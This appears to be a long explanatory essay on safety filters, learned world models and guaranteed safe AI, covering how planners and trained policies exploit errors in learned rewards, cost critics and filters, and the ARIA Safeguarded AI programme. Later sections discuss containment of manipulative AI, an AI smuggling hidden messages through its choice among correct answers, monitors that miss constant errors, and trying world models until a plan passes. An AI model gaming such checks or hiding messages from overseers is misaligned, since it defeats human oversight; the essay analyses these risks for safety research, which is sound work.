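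The hopping task shows why the last column is necessary. Even with the true reward, hard search did worse than the imitation policy, because the robot fell over after the 20 steps that the search simulated. Exploitation therefore explains only part of the loss with the learned score. In a window-opening task, hard search with a learned score improved the result from 295 to between 375 and 392.

### Costs that a critic underestimates

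Training can select for errors about safety as well as errors about reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy learns to earn reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of steps spent in hazard zones, below a limit. A learned function called a cost critic predicts the future cost of each action.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared these predictions with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes. In two standard training methods, the critics consistently underestimated cost across a range of tasks. The simulator's cost signals had no noise, so the bias came from the learning process rather than a faulty sensor.

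Gao and colleagues explain this as the optimizer's curse applied to costs. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, training steers it toward the action with the lowest predicted cost, and that prediction is usually too low.

The error then spreads, because the critic learns each state's cost partly from its own prediction for the next state. If taking the minimum lowers each of these predictions by 0.1, and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to almost 10. The cost limit in Gao and colleagues' main experiments was 25, so with this bias a policy with a true cost of nearly 35 would appear to meet the limit.

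To correct the bias, they stored unsafe states that the agent had visited and raised the predicted cost of similar states. The predictions moved close to the true costs, and the agent committed far fewer violations during training. This supports the view that underestimation had caused many of the violations, although the correction also directly steered the agent away from known hazards.

### Searches that did not exploit the model more

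In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) looked for exploitation in a planner with a learned safety constraint and found none. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering a hazard. One planner used the learned model's gradients to improve a plan found by a small random search. Two others used only random search, with 128 times as many samples.

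All the planners overestimated their future reward by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 points with a ten-step horizon and between 2.41 and 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. Gradient-based search was therefore no worse than the other kinds, though it might be expected to find more of the model's errors. Every planner in the study searched, so the comparison can't show whether search itself adds to the overestimate. Some of the overestimate comes from training the value function to predict unusually good results.

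The same study also has data on its safety constraint, which is closer to a filter. The constraint came from a network trained to predict the distance to the nearest hazard. Depending on the planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that already broke the constraint in the model. Most failures therefore happened because the planner had not found a plan that looked safe, rather than because the model had mistaken an unsafe plan for a safe one.

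The remaining violations came without warning. In 720 episodes, the slope-following planner had 12. The two random searches had 5 and 6 with the smaller number of samples, and 7 and 13 with 128 times as many. These counts rise with the amount of search, as they would if the planners were exploiting the constraint, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only a small difference between predicted and actual reward when its planner swung up a two-link pendulum. The paper attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which limits how far an error can grow.

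### What decides the direction during training

If a policy's training score depends on the filter's estimate ĥ, training can improve the score by raising either the true h or the error e. Liu and colleagues similarly split their planner's adjustments into a part that improves the true result and a part that increases the model's optimism. If the score depends on real outcomes, raising e doesn't directly improve the score, and lowers it when it leads to a crash.

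Suppose a car is learning to choose between two lanes. In the left lane, its radar overestimates distances by 4 m, so the safety filter intervenes less and the trip is one second shorter, but the car crashes on one trip in 1,000. Training gives one point for each second saved. If engineers also subtract a point for each intervention, the left lane scores better on both time and interventions. If they instead subtract 100 points for a crash, the left lane still scores higher, because the penalty averages only 0.1 points per trip. The penalty must exceed 1,000 points before training favours the right lane. The car must also crash often enough in training to learn from the penalty, and it needs about 3,000 trips in the left lane for a 95% chance of even one crash.

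Ending the episode after a crash acts as a penalty if the car would otherwise have earned more points. But if the car loses a point for each second until it arrives, crashing stops the losses and may improve its score.

*CriticHack* (2026) used a learned model to estimate from camera images whether a robot had opened a drawer, and trained the robot's policy on the model's scores. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. Training turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-object failures, which scored higher than the failures they replaced. This happened even though the model gave real successes the highest scores.

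Training can favour an error only if the error occurs during training. Much of the theory about training behind a filter assumes the filter makes no errors. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary, ordinary training behind it converges to the best safe policy. *FAITH* (2026) uses a learned filter and notes that this kind of result does not guarantee its controller's safety, because the filter is approximate.

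In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the robots train and operate with the same learned filter, and their policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. If the filter is perfect, a policy can avoid them only by proposing safe actions, but if it is imperfect, the policy could also avoid them by moving to states where the filter overestimates safety.

Engineers can avoid this by giving the filter the exact state in a simulator, but the policy may come to depend on the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only with a filter did markedly worse without it. Such a policy might drive towards an obstacle until the filter stops it. In a real car, where the filter has only an estimate of the state, the policy would spend much of its time near the edge of the safe set, where estimation errors matter most.

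| Conditions during training | Expected effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| The filter reads the exact state | No selection for the estimate's errors, but possible dependence on the filter |
| The filter reads the estimate, and only its interventions cost points | Moves towards states where the estimate is too high |
| The filter reads the estimate, and real failures cost less on average than the error gains | Moves towards states where the estimate is too high |
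| The filter reads the estimate, and real failures cost more on average than the error gains | Moves away from errors that caused failures in training |

These expectations follow from how the training score is calculated. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that tests them directly. Such an experiment would train an agent behind a filter with imperfect perception and measure whether the agent comes to spend more time where the estimate is too high.

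The nearest work is about keeping agents safe despite such errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a filter that accounts for uncertainty in its sensor readings and can be built into training. The filter in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state that is plausible given the perception system's output. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that an agent may violate its safety specification if the filter's model has a different structure from the real system.

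A direct test would be fairly easy in a simulator, where the true state is available. Researchers could train one group of agents with the exact state and another with the estimate, then compare the average value of e in the states each group visits.

### Pessimism and what it costs

One countermeasure is to make the estimate too cautious on purpose. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Their training rule raises the predicted probability for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data, so the overestimate is largest where the policy departs from the data.

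The agent then draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. This favours actions whose risk is underestimated, and the added pessimism works against that bias. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It still needs some real failures to learn from, and each of them ends the episode.

Too much pessimism can also reduce safety. In one of Younger's two tasks, increasing the safety margin from zero to 0.5 m reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%, while the reward fell to about a third of its peak. In the other task, which had more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m. At that margin, the planner often found no plan that met the constraint. When Gao and colleagues added a constant to every predicted cost, a constant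 of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

Other methods are pessimistic only where the model is uncertain. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter inside a learned model and rewards it for keeping the system in states that are safe and well understood. Such methods rely on a good measure of uncertainty. Bakshi and Bose subtracted the disagreement among five learned scores from the average of those scores. On the drawer task, this raised the result of hard search from 504 to 801 with synthetic comparisons, but with human comparisons the drawer opened in only one of ten runs. The five networks had learned from the same comparisons and shared many mistakes, so their disagreement underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

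### Short horizons

Planning less far ahead gives errors less time to build up, but the planner may miss dangers beyond its horizon, as the hopping robot did. The braking car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, or 25 steps at ten decisions a second, which is more than twice the safe horizon of 10.6 steps in the earlier example.

The car can still plan safely over one second if it has an accurate certificate, because h already includes its stopping distance. The planner then depends on h being right about everything after that second. In Younger's experiments, longer horizons made every planner safer, but each horizon used a separately trained model, which may explain part of the difference.

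### Staying close to the data

A planner can also limit how far it moves from behaviour that the model or score has learned from. Bakshi and Bose calculate what such a limit can guarantee. Suppose a planner has N proposals and spreads its choice equally over the k with the highest scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scoring error across the proposals. Then

true gain ≥ estimated gain − σ × √(N/k − 1)

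where both gains are measured against the average proposal.

If 256 proposals have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5, the best proposal scores about 2.8 above average, but the possible error is 0.5 × √255, or 8.0. Choosing it could mean a true loss of 5.2. If the planner spreads its choice over the best quarter of the proposals, the estimated gain falls to 1.3 and the possible error to 0.9, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.4. If σ is as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no selection method guarantees a gain, and the planner should not search.

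σ was estimated by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by their true results and counting how often the learned score agreed. A planner that adjusted its search to this estimate succeeded in every run of the drawer and plate tasks. It achieved 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's result, so it avoided the large losses but did not improve on the policy it started from. In the window task, it also gave up some of the benefit of searching.

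The ranking has to be independent of the errors it is meant to detect. When the person who had supplied the drawer comparisons also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the score and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened the drawer in all 10 runs when the other person ranked the pairs.

Staying close to the data does not always reduce performance. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on recorded behaviour, used the world model to choose among its plans, and allowed only five small adjustments, penalising departures from the original plan. The robot reached its goal in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 67.6% for the long search, and the method took one twenty-sixth of the computation. This works only if the recorded behaviour includes something close to a good plan.

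Collecting new data in the states the planner visits can remove the errors themselves. Bakshi and Bose replaced half of the 500 drawer comparisons with comparisons of the planner's own behaviour, and the result of hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, better than the imitation policy. But doing the same for a safety filter would mean collecting data in states where the filter may be wrong about the danger.

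Bhamidipaty and colleagues avoid new trials by asking people which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. They ask about realism because someone asked which sequence is better might choose one where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. The model's accuracy in a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 comparisons focused on the transitions where it was most uncertain. A program that knew the maze's true rules made these comparisons in place of human judges. The researchers measured the model's accuracy but did not test whether a planner could still exploit the remaining errors.

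## World-model accuracy in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

A planner can search a model for plans that score well or for plans that are provably safe in that model. Some AI researchers want very capable systems to act only on plans with such a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of these proposals and argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

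A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the model would describe how power stations, lines and customers respond to the AI's commands, and the specification might forbid overloading any line.

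The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its reasoning. In this form, the scheme is a safety filter with a much larger world model than usual.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no score to keep raising. This removes one source of Goodhart effects, but not the one in the 50-action example, where a planner with some other goal tried actions until one passed the filter.

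### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers could build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed |
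| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The latent world models in earlier sections would be at level 1. A single system can use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

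Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write world models for complicated environments. Language models could write the model as a program that people can read. Another method is Bayesian inference, which gives each theory T a probability P(T | D) based on the data D. This probability is usually impossible to calculate exactly, but approximations converge on it with more computing power. P(T | D) can itself be wrong, however, if every theory considered leaves out the same variable.

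The framework also allows for Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. Suppose a car plans to brake late and will crash only if the road is icy. If the model gives ice a probability of 1%, the risk of a crash is 1%. If the model gives only a range of 0 to 10%, the verifier has to assume 10%.

Human behaviour is even harder to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

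### The assumption behind the proof

Let W(x, u) be the set of states that the model allows after action u in state x, and let S₀ be a set of possible starting states. The verifier follows every path that the model allows from S₀ and proves that none of them breaks the specification. This result covers the real system if two further statements are true:

x₀ is in S₀

xₜ₊₁ is in W(xₜ, uₜ) at every step

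The real path is then one of the paths the verifier checked. With a robust safety filter, S₀ is the set of states within ε of the estimate, and the dynamics in the certificate take the place of W. Both statements are domain assumptions, like E in Michael Jackson's scheme, and no proof inside the model can establish them.

A model that satisfies the second statement is a sound over-approximation. It must allow every event that happens, and it may also allow events that never do. A model in which the car brakes at between 6 and 8 m/s² is sound on a dry road but not on ice, where the car brakes at only 2 m/s². A range from 2 to 8 m/s² covers both roads, but the car then needs a gap of 100 m at 20 m/s wherever it drives.

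The model's state must also include whatever the specification depends on. If the state leaves out a variable that can grow without limit and make the system unsafe, no margin is large enough, as the impossibility theorem for latent filters showed.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε per step, they say, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with a probability of at least

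(1 − ε)ⁿ

The risk accumulates with each step, as it does with each of a filter's repeated checks. An AI that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a 99% guarantee for that hour requires an ε of about three in ten million.

The formula is correct if ε bounds the probability of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. This bound must also hold for the plans the AI actually carries out, and an ε measured on ordinary behaviour may be too low for plans found by search. A sound over-approximation avoids this problem because its assumption covers every action in advance.

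### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon, and the station reported a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. An attempt to override the false signal failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

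Brian Cantwell Smith concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the alarm. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and engineers write both using the same model of the world. If that model contains missiles but no moon, the specification will also omit the moon, and the proof will succeed. Smith therefore preferred to call the result "relative consistency".

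A specification can also fail to express what its author wanted. In one of Smith's examples, a program must find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

Simulation does not test the model against the world, because engineers build the simulator from a model too. Smith thought that only experience in the real setting could do that, and hoped that the American missile defence system planned at the time would never be tested this way.

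Smith also wrote that no theory existed of the relationship between a model and the world, which now seems too strong for small systems. A motion-capture system can measure a robot's estimation error, and conformal prediction can turn the measurements into a probabilistic bound on that error. But these methods cover only the measured quantities, under conditions like those in which they were measured. Engineers at Thule, for example, could have calibrated their radar on thousands of aircraft without learning how it would respond to the moon.

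A sound model of Thule would have had to allow for strong echoes from objects other than missiles. With that model, nobody could have proved from the radar signal alone that an attack was under way. That would have been the right result, but it would have made the system useless for launching missiles within seconds and without human judgement.

### Requirements that nobody can prove

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had already objected that the step from what people want to a formal specification is necessarily informal. They also thought a specification is a useful check only if its authors write it independently of the program. In practice, when a program fails, engineers change the program or the specification in light of the other, so the two stop being independent.

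Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, simplifying and reusing its proof, and that nobody would do that with 20,000 lines of program verification. They predicted that no automatic verifier would ever report "VERIFIED" for a large program.

*Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, credited the paper with excellent observations but accused it of attacking only the most naive view of verification. The paper's prediction about automation has aged badly, but its point about specifications still holds because it would apply even to a perfect verifier. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who did receive the message. They would know that the program was provably correct, but not how reliable it was or what would happen outside its working limits.

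They also warned that belief in a proof can lead engineers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified.

In a February 2020 column, "Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?", the safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had studied over 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Unsafe commands usually came from a controller, human or computer, that had a wrong model of the process it controlled. In her view, formal verification would have prevented none of these accidents, because it shows only that two formal models are consistent.

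The column also criticised a National Academies report for suggesting that engineers could design software first and work out its requirements later. The report's editors, Jackson, Millett and Thomas, replied that the report made the same arguments as Leveson and called for safety requirements to shape the design from the start. Leveson withdrew the criticism.

Leveson's cases are not a random sample, and they are accidents rather than attacks. A programming error that would almost never cause an accident can still be dangerous if an attacker looks for it, so verification may prevent more harm in computer security than her accident reports suggest.

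### Exact prediction and safe limits

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have raised these objections again about the physical and social systems that powerful AI would affect. One proposed application is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Critics argue that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person requires simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

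Defenders reply that a safety proof does not need an exact prediction, because it could rely on a simpler sufficient condition. For example, a virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so software could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. This check needs a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells.

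This is a much better problem to have, but it still requires assumptions about the domain. The protein model must never miss a pair that allows entry, and a sequence must have no other way to cause harm. Critics mention that a gene-editing tool could instead insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

A low average error rate would not be enough either, because a person or an AI could keep trying dangerous designs until one passed. A planner can do the same with a safety filter.

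Another objection is that nobody can measure the starting conditions. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring these facts from data and allowing for uncertainty.

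Defenders point out that a model can leave many details open and still support a useful claim, for example that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The claim remains useful for longer when uncertainty grows slowly. A 1 mm uncertainty about position that doubles at every step reaches a kilometre after 20 steps. A model that allows for that much uncertainty is still sound, but it can no longer rule anything out.

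For this reason, defenders suggest verifying one short period at a time, before it begins. In one design, a capable but untrusted controller operates only while a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier has to check only a couple of steps ahead. The backup filters for robots work similarly.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about accuracy more generally by arguing that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way events might unfold. For example, an AI could know how to cause a blackout without anyone having a sound model of the whole grid. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no human could audit.

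### Allowing for what people might do

Physical limits provide a sound model of some human behaviour. For example, a model might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to stop, during which the pedestrian can cover 7.5 m, so the car has to allow that much room to the side. At 5 m/s it stops in about 0.6 seconds and has to allow only 1.9 m. The proof doesn't require a model of the pedestrian's psychology, but the car must drive slowly near people.

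A conversation has no comparable limit. Critics ask what an over-approximation of human psychology would look like, and how a specification could forbid an AI from exploiting that psychology. If the model allows a reader to respond to a message in any way, no message is provably safe.

Defenders largely concede this point. They do not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for other problems that depend on what particular individuals do. For systems that might manipulate people, they instead propose containment, in which the AI would communicate only through solutions to formally stated problems.

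Even a correct solution could carry a hidden message if the AI can choose among many correct ones. With 1,000 acceptable answers and the option of not answering, the AI can convey about ten bits per question. If the verifier also proves that there is only one acceptable answer, the AI can only give it or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. But useful problems with provably only one acceptable answer may be rare, and the bits add up over many questions.

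Critics find the argument for the programme inconsistent because advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when discussing why guarantees matter. Defenders reply that many narrow applications could together cover many systems, including electricity grids, supply chains and secure software. Protecting these systems would also limit the damage that an uncontained AI, or a person using one, could do. That benefit is plausible, but it differs from a guarantee about the AI itself.

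Engineers used formal analysis to show that part of the design of the software that guided NASA's Perseverance rover to its landing on Mars was free of certain errors. This analysis covered only the computer and did not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the total risk to software.

### Monitoring the model

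Advocates also want to monitor the system in operation and have a trusted backup take over if observations stop matching the world model. One critic thinks this is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

A conditional guarantee can still be useful, because the monitor tests its condition. But the monitor can test only the part of the condition that affects the observations, so it would miss a radar that always overstates distance by 4 m.

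The backup also needs a model that stays valid after the main one fails. Switching off a factory robot's motors may be safe in almost any circumstances, but a car that detects ice only 28 m from an obstacle has no safe action left, whichever controller is running.

### When perception builds the model

A self-driving car constantly updates part of its world model, using neural networks to detect other vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings in data from cameras and laser scanners. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that engineers can build a highly reliable guard to check the car's planned actions, but that the guard simulates those actions in the model built from these detections. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, the guard will approve driving through the spot where the pedestrian is standing.

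Bloomfield and Rushby describe two attitudes to this problem. From what they call the dependability perspective, developers must understand almost completely how a critical system works, and no amount of testing can provide that understanding for a large neural network. From the trustworthiness perspective, testing, analysis and restrictions on use can provide some assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability but think both perspectives have merit.

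A proposed near-term remedy is to give the guard a simpler model and its own sensor. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can work from a radar and basic vehicle dynamics. Engineers can justify strong claims about it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Outside that setting, it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

To reduce such interventions, they add another learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The intermediate system might classify the object only as a possible hazard and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake doesn't have to act. The intermediate system does not have to guarantee safety.

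This design works best if the systems fail independently. In the ideal case Dalrymple and colleagues give, two components that each fail once in n uses fail together only once in n² uses. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million. But if a shared cause, such as heavy rain, disables both once in 10,000 uses, the joint failure rate is about 100 times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that engineers find it difficult to show how much diversity helps in a particular case.

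In the longer term, they would instead like the car to use its world model to predict what its sensors should detect, then correct the model to reduce the prediction error, much as a Kalman filter does. Large errors would trigger slower reasoning or a different model. Comparing predictions with sensor readings gives continuous evidence about the model's accuracy, but not about constant errors.

### Robotics methods in an open-ended world

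Each method that supports guarantees for robots requires something from the world. The next table shows where an AI with a much broader task might have what each method requires.

| What the guarantee needs | Where it could exist | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An error bound that always holds | Sensors, machines and physical limits on movement | Beliefs, markets and political reactions |
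| Recorded runs with known outcomes | Short tasks that operators repeat often | Rare disasters and conditions that the AI itself creates |
| Independent measurements | Quantities such as temperature, load and position | Harms that only human judges can recognise, if one message can mislead them all |
| A safe fallback | Machines that can stop and grids that can disconnect customers | Actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous design |

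A grid controller could have something from the middle column in every row. An AI that advises a government would have little from that column, because its most important effects depend on how people respond. If its specification covers both its hardware and those effects, a rigorous model of the hardware will not make up for a poor model of how people respond.

Data can be scarce even for a well-understood system. A conformal threshold with a 1% failure probability needs at least 99 recorded runs. If one run is a year of operating a national grid, that means at least 99 years of records from a grid that has not changed significantly.

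Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler example of inference from testing. They say that if a car drives a million miles without human intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence for that figure is fairly weak, because a car with that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. The 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive.

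Records also describe how people behaved, whereas a certificate has to cover what the AI will do. Zou (2026) makes this distinction between prediction and causal reasoning in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. Suppose that drivers in the records always slowed down in fog and therefore rarely crashed. A model trained on those records could predict their crashes accurately but be unreliable for predicting what happens when a car drives fast in fog. Zou adds that learned world models usually do not represent the assumptions and operating limits that a safety claim depends on.

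The theorem about exploitable models concerns wrong rankings of policies, not sound bounds on what can happen, so it does not rule out guarantees for broad systems. But the most useful ways to limit exploitation are hardest to apply to an AI whose purpose is to do something new. These include using short horizons, keeping behaviour close to the data, and running new trials in the states a planner visits.

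### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas that the sources describe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its budget as £59 million. When it began in 2024, with David Dalrymple as director, it aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

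In November 2025, the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple expected ordinary AI progress to soon supply many of the abilities this research was meant to develop. The programme would instead expand its software for writing models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

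Nora Ammann, the programme's director, set out the new plan in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million reserved for the cancelled research went to the software tools. Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

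Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because manufacturers build computer chips to match a formal description. A model of a program is therefore much closer to reality than a model of a biological virus or a crowd. A firewall specification can also be written entirely in terms of data packets, which the software handles directly. Concluding that a power station is secure still requires domain assumptions, such as that the chip works as described and that nobody connects a laptop behind the firewall.

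ARIA's programme still aims to develop a common language for models that combine software, physical processes, chance and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA also lists active projects on certifying AI agents in the world and on certificates for systems that behave randomly. This work would let engineers express more kinds of uncertainty and prove more about them, but engineers would still have to identify which uncertainties a particular hospital or grid has.

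### What cheaper proofs change

By November 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major theorems. A small program can check every step of such a proof, so people do not have to trust the AI that found it. This removes much of the practical objection in De Millo and colleagues' paper, which assumed that people would have to read verifications and redo them whenever a program changed.

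How much better proofs improve overall safety depends on where the remaining risk lies. The probability that a guarantee fails is at most the probability that the world model is wrong plus the probability that the proof is wrong. If these are 5% and 1%, the bound is 6%, and perfect proofs would lower it to 5%. For the braking car, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, and eliminating that work would not reveal that the radar overestimates distance by 4 m.

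Making proofs easier to produce can help engineers build better models. Engineers often simplify a model to make a proof manageable, for example by assuming a fixed friction or ignoring a delay. With more powerful provers, they could keep those details or allow a wider range of values. They could also repeat the proof whenever new data changed the model. A failed proof can be useful too, because the counterexample may reveal an unstated assumption.

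ARIA also expects proof checkers to provide better training feedback for AI, since a proof has to cover every case, not only those tested. Such feedback is harder to game than tests, but an AI can still exploit a weak specification, as in Smith's example of a program that factors 14 into 1 and 14, which would pass a perfect proof checker.

When proofs take little effort to produce, people can also try many sets of assumptions until one gives the result they want. Suppose an AI can choose from 20 world models, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsound. The probability that at least one is unsound is 64%, so the 5% figure no longer describes the risk if the AI may use any model in which its plan passes. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the model before the search begins, or by requiring the plan to be safe in all 20.

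Ammann's thesis recognises that as proof search grows, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding ways for people to find hidden assumptions and examine unusual cases. It also aims to get evidence that a proof refers to the system in use rather than a different version.

An AI could help with this by listing everything that might produce a strong radar echo over Greenland, and the list might well include the moon. Someone would still have to measure how strong the moon's echo is at that radar, or rely on a measurement that others had taken.
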